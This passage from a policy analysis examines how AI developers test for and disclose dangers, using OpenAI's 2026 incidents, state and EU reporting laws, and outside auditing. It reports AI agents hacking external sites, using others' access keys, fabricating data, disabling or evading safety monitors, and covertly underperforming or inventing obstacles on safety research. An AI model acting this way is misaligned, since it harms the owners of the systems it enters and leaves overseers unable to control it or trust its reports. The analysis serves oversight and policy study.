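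The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. If OpenAI sent its report before the news story, it told a regulator that could compel disclosure while withholding the information from legislators who lacked that power. Without the report's date, we can't tell whether this happened.

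Unnamed insiders gave Reuters a less innocent account, reported by Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two said that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four said that others at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the internal investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Such resistance would fit the theory that fear of lawsuits makes companies investigate less, but outsiders can't check either side's version. The insiders were right that the incident had happened, which makes the rest of their account more credible but doesn't prove it.

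### Faster reports after September

By September 9, six groups of investigators had found agents' messages on more than ten other websites. OpenAI's disclosures then became much more frequent. It published six misalignment reports on September 16, and set up a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). On September 25, it described its agents' unexpected dealings with several US government websites (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*). It disclosed four more incidents on October 16 and two on October 20.

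The delays also got shorter. The wiki stayed out of the news for 75 days after OpenAI's staff apparently found it. An agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot on September 20, and OpenAI reported it five days later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed on October 20 had happened 14 and 17 days earlier, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors*.

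This fits Jung and Kwon's prediction that bad news from outside can lead a company to release milder bad news of its own. After the wiki story, people had reason to suspect that OpenAI was hiding a good deal, so a list of moderately embarrassing incidents could improve its reputation. OpenAI may instead have accepted the criticism and built a better process. Both explanations fit the dates so far, but only the first predicts that OpenAI would disclose less often if public attention, and with it suspicion, faded.

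Some of OpenAI's disclosures were delayed because it had not looked for the incidents. It rated two of the incidents in the October 16 batch as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI found cases like these because it had started a broad review of how its agents used the internet. A company determined to stay ignorant would have kept such a review as narrow as possible. But outside researchers were already searching the web for the same agents, so OpenAI could expect someone else to find part of what it missed.

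### Publishing unwelcome results

The six reports of September 16 described models that had hidden their mistakes, invented data and shared files without permission. In one case, a model couldn't find a California county's earnings figures, so it used somebody else's access key without authorization. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. In another case, a model had the right answer about the names of some lakes but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes both cases.

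Most outsiders would never have heard of these cases if OpenAI had not published them. But OpenAI chose which six to publish and said they were an initial set, not a full account of known problems, as A News reported. They were also mild compared with the break-in, which was already public. And they supported OpenAI's public argument for slowing down. A company that wants its rivals to slow down as well has a reason to show that the danger is real. OpenAI argued in the same announcement that the industry could not responsibly keep growing at maximum speed for much longer, and Altman had asked Congress whether a joint slowdown would break antitrust law.

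When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two weeks earlier, it warned that the model was more likely than earlier models to conceal its reasoning, which makes it harder for people to check what the model is doing. OpenAI was trying to win business customers back from Anthropic at the time (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*), so the warning could have cost it sales. OpenAI also said at launch that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and had drawn about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

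The lower count of flags could mean that the model misbehaves less or that its misbehavior is harder to see. Astra was also more aware of when it was being tested, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this limited what it could learn from its own tests, according to Transformer. Readers could question the lower count only because the unflattering results were public.

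### Covert underperformance

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published on November 4, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that developers simply conceal what they find. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that when they used Astra for safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

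To measure the problem, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. It then used a hidden checklist to score how much of each task the model completed. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports the results.

| Runs counted | Gap between capabilities and safety versions |
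|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points (16% against 10%) |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs where Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs where it expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. OpenAI thought the most likely explanation was excessive caution, since much of this research involves work such as training models to evade monitors. It found no sign that Astra was underperforming strategically. Astra's gap grew from almost nothing during one stage of training, but OpenAI couldn't identify the cause. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior because Astra seldom wrote down a decision to do less, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

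The result matters for dangerous-capability testing because developers increasingly use AI models to build and run their evaluations. If such a model quietly does less when the work looks like a safety test, elicitation will be weak even though nobody at the company intended this.

The publicity argument doesn't explain why OpenAI published this study. Unlike the ability to break into networks, a tendency to invent excuses makes a model less appealing to buyers, so OpenAI gave something up by disclosing it. Few outsiders could have run the same study, because it relied on the model's private reasoning and on records of employees' daily use. OpenAI may have hoped for help in finding the cause, or wanted credit with regulators after the wiki. Its alignment researchers, who build their careers on published work, may also have pushed for publication.

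The timing reflects less well on OpenAI. Staff first reported the problem on August 20, two weeks before Astra's release, and the public learned of it 62 days after the release. OpenAI needed some of that time to measure the problem behind the complaints, and a hasty announcement might have been wrong. But safety researchers outside OpenAI were using Astra in the meantime. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, who noticed in September that the model kept making subtle mistakes in work for the institute but not in work for a youth arts charity. OpenAI could easily have given an early warning that it was investigating the problem, which would have been useful to people like this employee.

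The delay also shows that a long silence doesn't necessarily mean a company is hiding something. OpenAI took 76 days to publish this finding voluntarily, about as long as the wiki took to become public against the company's wishes.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users and exceeded its authority. This is the clearest case of a bad test result stopping a product. The company had planned an October launch, and the cancellation left it with no new flagship to show at its annual developer conference. It disclosed the decision in late September, just before the conference (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

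The decision cost OpenAI perhaps only a month of sales of a model that might have annoyed its customers. The company kept working on the underlying model for use in later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI could have delayed the launch without giving a reason. Explaining the decision showed legislators that the company was willing to stop, which many of them doubted at the time, and let customers know that a more capable model was on the way.

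OpenAI had done something similar on a smaller scale in July. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. In the same post, OpenAI praised the model's ability to solve difficult, open-ended problems.

Developers sometimes release a model despite bad test results, and they can get credit for publishing those results without acting on them. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card for the GPT-6.2 models reported that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI released both models anyway.

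### Cases that never become public

All of these cases are public, which makes them a poor sample of what developers know. Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources in an Axios story, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. The sources said that most of the results were not public and that the incidents were not known to have caused tangible harm. Senator Richard Blumenthal, in a letter to OpenAI, quoted an unnamed employee of the company who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" (Blumenthal, 2026). If these accounts are right, the published cases are a tiny fraction of the total. Most of the unpublished incidents may be trivial, but only the companies can confirm that.

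An example with invented numbers shows how misleading such a sample can be. Suppose a developer has 1,000 incidents, of which 20 harm an outsider. It publishes 18 of those 20, because the victims might speak up, and 49 of the other 980. Of the 67 published incidents, 27% harmed an outsider, compared with 2% of all incidents. A second developer with the same 1,000 incidents that published only the 18 would look nearly four times safer to readers who counted published incidents.

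This makes it risky to compare companies by their publicly known incidents. OpenAI accounts for most of the detailed public cases of 2026. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) noted that Anthropic has also disclosed several. Far less is public about misbehavior by models from Google, Meta and xAI. Their models may behave better or have fewer chances to misbehave, or the companies may investigate less or disclose less. Judging companies by the number of incidents would penalize OpenAI for its reports and give its competitors a reason not to publish their own.

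The sample also overrepresents incidents, because they often leave evidence outside the company, while dangerous-capability findings usually don't. No case in the table shows a developer hiding an alarming capability result, but a result that was successfully hidden wouldn't appear there.

Tests that nobody ran are even harder to find. In a rare public example of a missed chance to look, OpenAI left a monitoring system off during its hacking tests. This doesn't seem to have been strategic ignorance, since OpenAI was already using such monitoring on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' coding with AI. Outsiders know about the gap only because the agents got into Hugging Face and OpenAI had to explain how.

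## Laws and government agreements on testing and reporting

By December 2026, California and the European Union had rules in force for developers of the most advanced models. New York's rules were due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and the US federal government relied mostly on agreements with the companies. Illinois had also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

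| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Must the developer test? | Only as its own framework promises | Much as in California | Yes |
| Who chooses the tests? | The developer | The developer | The developer, within common standards |
| Who receives incident reports? | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
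| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code |
| Models used only inside the company | Private summaries of any risk assessment | Private reports | Covered mainly if the model is headed for the market |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

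### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how the company sets capability thresholds, tests models against them, uses outside assessors and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, along with their results.

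SB 53 does not list any tests that a developer must run. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A company could therefore write a framework with a few easy tests, but it must then comply with that framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't.

This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, because each specific promise is one more the company could break. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders will then see the change, which helps them judge whether the company moved a threshold because it had learned something or because its models were about to cross it.

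The fines are small compared with what a bad result might cost. In the earlier $10 billion example, a developer that would lose $500 million by disclosing a bad result expected to be $10 million worse off if it ran the test. If it had promised the test in its framework and then skipped it, a single $1 million fine would still leave it $9 million better off than if it had tested, so the fine alone would not persuade it to test. It might also lose customers or face lawsuits, and a court could find several violations.

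A developer could also lawfully avoid learning about many dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model helped criminals carry out 100 separate attacks on hospitals, each costing $20 million, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single attack would meet the threshold. A developer that had never studied an unfamiliar danger might also argue that it was not foreseeable.

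The computing threshold leaves another gap because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. If developers find more efficient ways to train, a model with dangerous abilities can fall below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

SB 53 is stricter about honesty. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This makes it harder to use secrecy as an excuse to withhold information, although the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the full version.

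*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends this approach. Singer and colleagues argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench the wrong policies, while waiting could leave people unprotected. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules, with companies designing their own practices and government bodies checking the companies' claims. They also think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Strengthening evaluation seems more important, since a state that can't test a model has little to check a company's claims against.

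### New York's faster deadline

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to bring it much closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states require developers to publish frameworks that explain their approach to catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

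New York's law therefore has the same basic weakness. A developer mostly decides which findings to produce, and the state receives them afterward.

The biggest difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which will be 72 hours in New York and is normally 15 days in California. In the earlier example of a software flaw that cost hospitals $10 million a week, 12 extra days of warning would be worth about $17 million, provided the state passed the warning on. But a company often knows little after three days. OpenAI needed more than a month to produce its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. A short first report with a fuller one later would avoid much of this problem.

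New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system. The state attorney general can enforce the law, but victims can't use it to sue, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. In both states, developers therefore face enforcement by only a few officials, who may have other priorities.

### A duty to test in Europe

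The EU's AI Act goes further than either state law because it requires testing. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

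The details are in the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, or show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the Code must assess four dangers for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, and their evaluations should include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. Testers are supposed to try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out a model's capabilities, and to guard against models that deliberately underperform. Before putting a model on the market, the company sends a report on its assessments and testing to the AI Office, the part of the Commission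 that supervises these models.

This comes closest to the combination of compulsory testing and disclosure that worked for medicines. But the FDA's staff examine a drug's data before it is approved and the agency can refuse approval, whereas the AI Office has no such approval step. A developer also chooses most of its own tests and has some room to decide what counts as state of the art. It could formally comply with a weak evaluation unless someone at the AI Office noticed.

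The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to impose fines. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. A 2% chance of paying that much is an expected cost of $12 million, more than the $10 million that the developer in the example would save by skipping a test.

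The same fine is less effective against a company that has already found a dangerous capability. If disclosure would cost the company $500 million, it gains by hiding the result unless its chance of paying the full $600 million is above 83%. Large fines are therefore better at getting developers to investigate than at getting them to disclose what they find, at least when the regulator has no other way of learning the results.

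### Would the German wiki have counted?

Under SB 53, OpenAI had to report its agents' use of the German wiki only if it counted as a "critical safety incident," which can take four forms:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
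- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The wiki caused no deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last of these could apply. The agents were helping each other evade restrictions, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether they had deceived it and whether a catastrophe had become materially more likely. There is an exception for evaluations designed to draw out deception, but it probably wouldn't cover agents that were supposed to be answering other kinds of test questions.

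California said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The break-in was more serious than the wiki, which suggests that the wiki would not have met the threshold either. When Newsom signed the law, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) listed cyberattacks and unsafe behavior by autonomous systems as examples of what companies would have to report. The law's text, however, covers such events only if they cause enormous harm, injure someone or reveal certain kinds of deception.

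New York's definition is close enough to California's that it probably excludes the wiki incident too. In Europe, a "serious incident" involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The man who spent hours cleaning up the wiki has a fair complaint, but the harm hardly fits any of these categories. The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits the Hugging Face incident much better. OpenAI still reported the wiki incident to the Commission, perhaps because it read the rules broadly or preferred to be safe.

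California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't monitor its agents may never discover an incident it would have to report. OpenAI had left its usual monitoring off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A reporting deadline would work better if developers also had a duty to monitor their agents.

In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also wanted proposals for requiring outside evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of their frameworks. On November 18, California published recommendations for new legislation that included safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif.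 As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). These proposals don't change what companies must report until the legislature acts.

If the bar were so low that developers had to report every odd action by an agent, officials could receive thousands of trivial reports and miss the important one. The wiki suggests a better rule, which is to report any unauthorized action an agent takes on a computer system that the developer doesn't own. A developer can apply that rule without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and it would cover the incidents whose victims most need to hear from the company.

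### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use their strongest models for months before releasing them, and some models are never released, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A law that applies only when a product goes on sale would not cover these models.

SB 53 partly covers models that developers use internally. A large developer's framework must address the danger from these models, including the danger that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the office about.

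Because SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment a company has made, a company that has made none has nothing to summarize. Its framework may commit it to making some, but the company decides how many and how thorough they are. For internal models, SB 53 therefore mostly requires companies to disclose findings they already have.

The AI Act is stronger in most ways but may be weaker here, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development. Signatories are also expected to report how they use the model internally. But these duties concern models that developers intend to put on the market. A developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a prototype it will never sell, even if hundreds of copies are running.

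The 2026 paper *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what companies should disclose about internal models. It proposes a list of questions, including these:

| Subject | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models have moved ahead of public ones in areas such as hacking |
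| Use | How long the models typically work without human direction |
| Use | What share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | Whether the company has tried to make the model fool its monitors |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, and who has access |

Companies would find it hard to leave some of these questions unanswered. If a regulator asks whether a company has tried to make its model fool the monitors, the regulator learns something even if the answer is "no". A standard form would prevent developers with bad results from passing as ones that haven't tested, at least for the tests on the form. It would not force anyone to run a test, but a company might be embarrassed to answer "no" every three months.

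The paper recommends giving the public only general summaries and sending the details to regulators and trusted outsiders, which it argues would address most concerns about trade secrets and security. It concedes that summaries can't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads, and that this risk could lead a company to avoid the assessment. It also suggests that companies report benchmark scores whenever they make a major update to their internal models, and at least every 90 days.

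Confidentiality can reduce that temptation. California exempts both incident reports and summaries about internal use from its public records law. Suppose public disclosure of a bad result would cost the developer in the example $500 million, but a private report would cost $200 million, through delays and official pressure. The expected cost of reporting would fall from $50 million to $20 million, and the test would be worth $20 million to the developer instead of −$10 million. But network defenders would not learn of the result unless the state told them. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it includes no general duty to warn people at risk.

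### The federal government

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out any licensing requirement. Thirty days would be plenty of time to run a test that already exists, since AISI needed only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. If government staff run their own tests during that period, they produce findings that a developer might have preferred not to have, but a developer can decline to give them access.

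Events the same month showed why a company might hesitate to decline. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the law and national security publication Lawfare, described the result as licensing in practice.

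Under this kind of licensing, a company that expects trouble if it surprises the government has a reason to test thoroughly and report early. But nobody has published a standard for which results would keep a model on the market. If officials might remove the product over any alarming finding, an unclear finding is safest for the company. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November. So outsiders can't tell what the companies have agreed to or whether they are doing it.

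On September 29, the White House announced a nonbinding accord in which major AI companies agreed to develop AI responsibly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Duball calls it a self-regulatory framework in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A company that signed could skip a test or keep a finding to itself without breaking any law, unless another rule required testing or disclosure.

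Congress could replace this arrangement. In November, legislators were debating a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Unlike SB 53, such a law would require someone other than the developer to produce findings, so a developer could no longer avoid unfavorable findings by choosing not to investigate. Its effect would depend on who picked and paid the auditor and how much access the auditor had.

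A federal law could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The Trump administration wants one national law instead of differing state laws. If Congress replaced the state laws with only voluntary commitments, developers would lose their clearest legal duty to follow their own frameworks.

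### California's case against OpenAI

The first lawsuit by a state over the agents' cyberattacks relies on older and more general laws. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of telling the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies.

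California's complaint against OpenAI contains one of the few statistics about how much a developer keeps to itself. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, at most about a third, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor, but the state can't easily tell. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

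OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major developer had identified, and that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first point is partly fair, since NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't have been. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

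California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The bigger threats are an order to change how OpenAI tests its models and a demand that it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

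The suit could make other developers more or less willing to look for incidents, depending on which claims succeed. OpenAI could tell investigators about more than 80 incidents partly because it had gone back and looked for them, and the number then made headlines. A company that had searched less would have had less to admit. But California also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing warning signs and of failing to monitor its tests, so not looking is part of the alleged offense. Developers will have a stronger reason to watch their agents if the state wins mainly on the monitoring claims, but they may prefer not to look for incidents if it wins mainly because OpenAI knew about them and kept quiet.

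A group of 15 states also wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball mentions reports of a growing federal investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

In 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymized annual totals of critical safety incidents, counting only those it has reviewed. If even the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify as a critical safety incident, the first report could show few incidents or none. A low number would not be evidence that developers rarely lose control of their models.

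### Promises and rules

Voluntary commitments have led to more disclosure than their critics might have expected. OpenAI published 27 incidents, although SB 53 probably required it to report few, if any, of them. In its September 16 disclosure framework, quoted by Reuters, OpenAI promised to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain," which is a much lower threshold than SB 53's.

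Voluntary agreements are also quick. The White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, whereas New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect a year and a half later. When a new model makes the old tests too easy, a company can revise them in an afternoon, while a legislature might need another year to change the law. When SB 53 passed, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that it would make developers spend time on "hypothetical risks" instead of real harms. The complaint looks weaker after the break-ins of 2026, but it is still a fair reason to avoid writing detailed tests into law before anyone knows which dangers matter.

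A voluntary public promise can also have legal force. California's suit alleges that customers and the public relied on OpenAI's assurances about safe testing, and SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

Enforcing companies' promises works only when the promises are public and specific. A court can decide whether a company ran the hacking test it promised, but it would struggle to decide whether the company had developed AI "responsibly." If courts start to enforce promises strictly, companies that made clear ones will face more legal risk than those that made vague ones or none. A legal minimum would reduce this disadvantage, because every large developer would have to promise at least that much.

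A purely voluntary commitment is also weakest when disclosure matters most. A developer loses little by publishing a reassuring test or a mild incident. If it finds something that could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, it can reinterpret the commitment or leave the agreement, and no official is responsible for stopping it. OpenAI disclosed much more after outsiders found the wiki, which suggests that it acted partly from fear of exposure and not only because of the promise of transparency.

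A developer that reports its failures alone looks worse than its silent competitors, so companies sometimes want rules that make everyone report. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI may have wanted its competitors to report too, or it may have wanted an advantage over smaller rivals, since it could handle the paperwork more easily. Either motive would lead it to support the same law, but the disadvantage of reporting alone is a good argument for passing one.

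In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organizations, and AB 1405, which will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, but an audit can help reduce their liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This will attract developers that expect good results, but those that suspect their models are dangerous can still decline an audit, and no California law requires them to find out whether they are right.

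## Outside testers, researchers and whistleblowers

In the $10 billion example, a developer that bore 5% of the harm would not pay $50 million for a test worth $990 million to society. A charity or a government might pay for it instead. But the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer still decides whether to give a tester access. It may refuse even a free test if it would lose heavily from a bad result being published.

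Independent researchers and rival companies can work without the developer's help, but they can usually test only what it sells. Employees know much more, but may lose their jobs if they talk.

| Who looks or tells | Who pays | Who can block it | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators working with the developer | The developer, donors or a government | The developer, by refusing access or redacting the report | Dangers outside the agreed scope, or that take too long to find |
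| Independent researchers | Universities, donors or the researchers themselves | The developer, by closing accounts or threatening to sue | Unreleased models, and abilities that safeguards hide |
| Rival developers | The rival | The developer, by refusing the rival's business, or a regulator that ignores the report | Flaws the rival shares, and models that take few customers from it |
| Employees | The employee, in lost pay and prospects | The employer, through contracts, internal secrecy or dismissal | Dangers that nobody at the company has looked for |

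### Working on the developer's terms

Some outside evaluators said in July 2026 that developers were giving them days instead of weeks with a new model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit, which makes long tests nearly impossible. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, at the median of 15.4 hours each, would take almost eight days if done one after another. AISI had four days with the model, so it must have done several runs at once.

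Good tests are also expensive to build. One company wanted EquiStamp, an evaluation firm, to write a harder hacking test that used serious, unpublished software flaws. Such flaws sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it.

Evaluators can't easily complain about these conditions. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not get access to the next model. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from developers, but it accepts access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Refusing fees makes METR more independent, but a developer can still punish it by withholding access.

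There is good evidence from pollution control that it matters who picks and pays the inspector. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random and pay them from a common fund, while other factories kept choosing and paying their own. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Researchers also rechecked some of these auditors' readings, which may explain part of the difference.

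Evaluators also need to know which version of a model they are testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer could show an evaluator one version and sell another. The paper suggests giving each version an identifying code that reveals nothing else about it. A developer can also limit what evaluators investigate, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to look at only one week of the Hugging Face affair.

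Companies can limit what outside evaluators publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, under which an evaluator needed the company's consent to publish confidential information. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote each company a private report. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could include in the public report. Evaluators need at least the right to say that a company removed something important, or readers won't know that anything is missing.

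### From evaluations to audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes replacing these private agreements with something closer to financial auditing. Auditors would check developers' safety and security claims against non-public evidence, including training records, internal decisions and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before outsiders use it.

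Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. They recommend AAL-1, which matches the best practice at the time, as the minimum for advanced AI. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is AAL-2, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit partly depends on the company's honesty.

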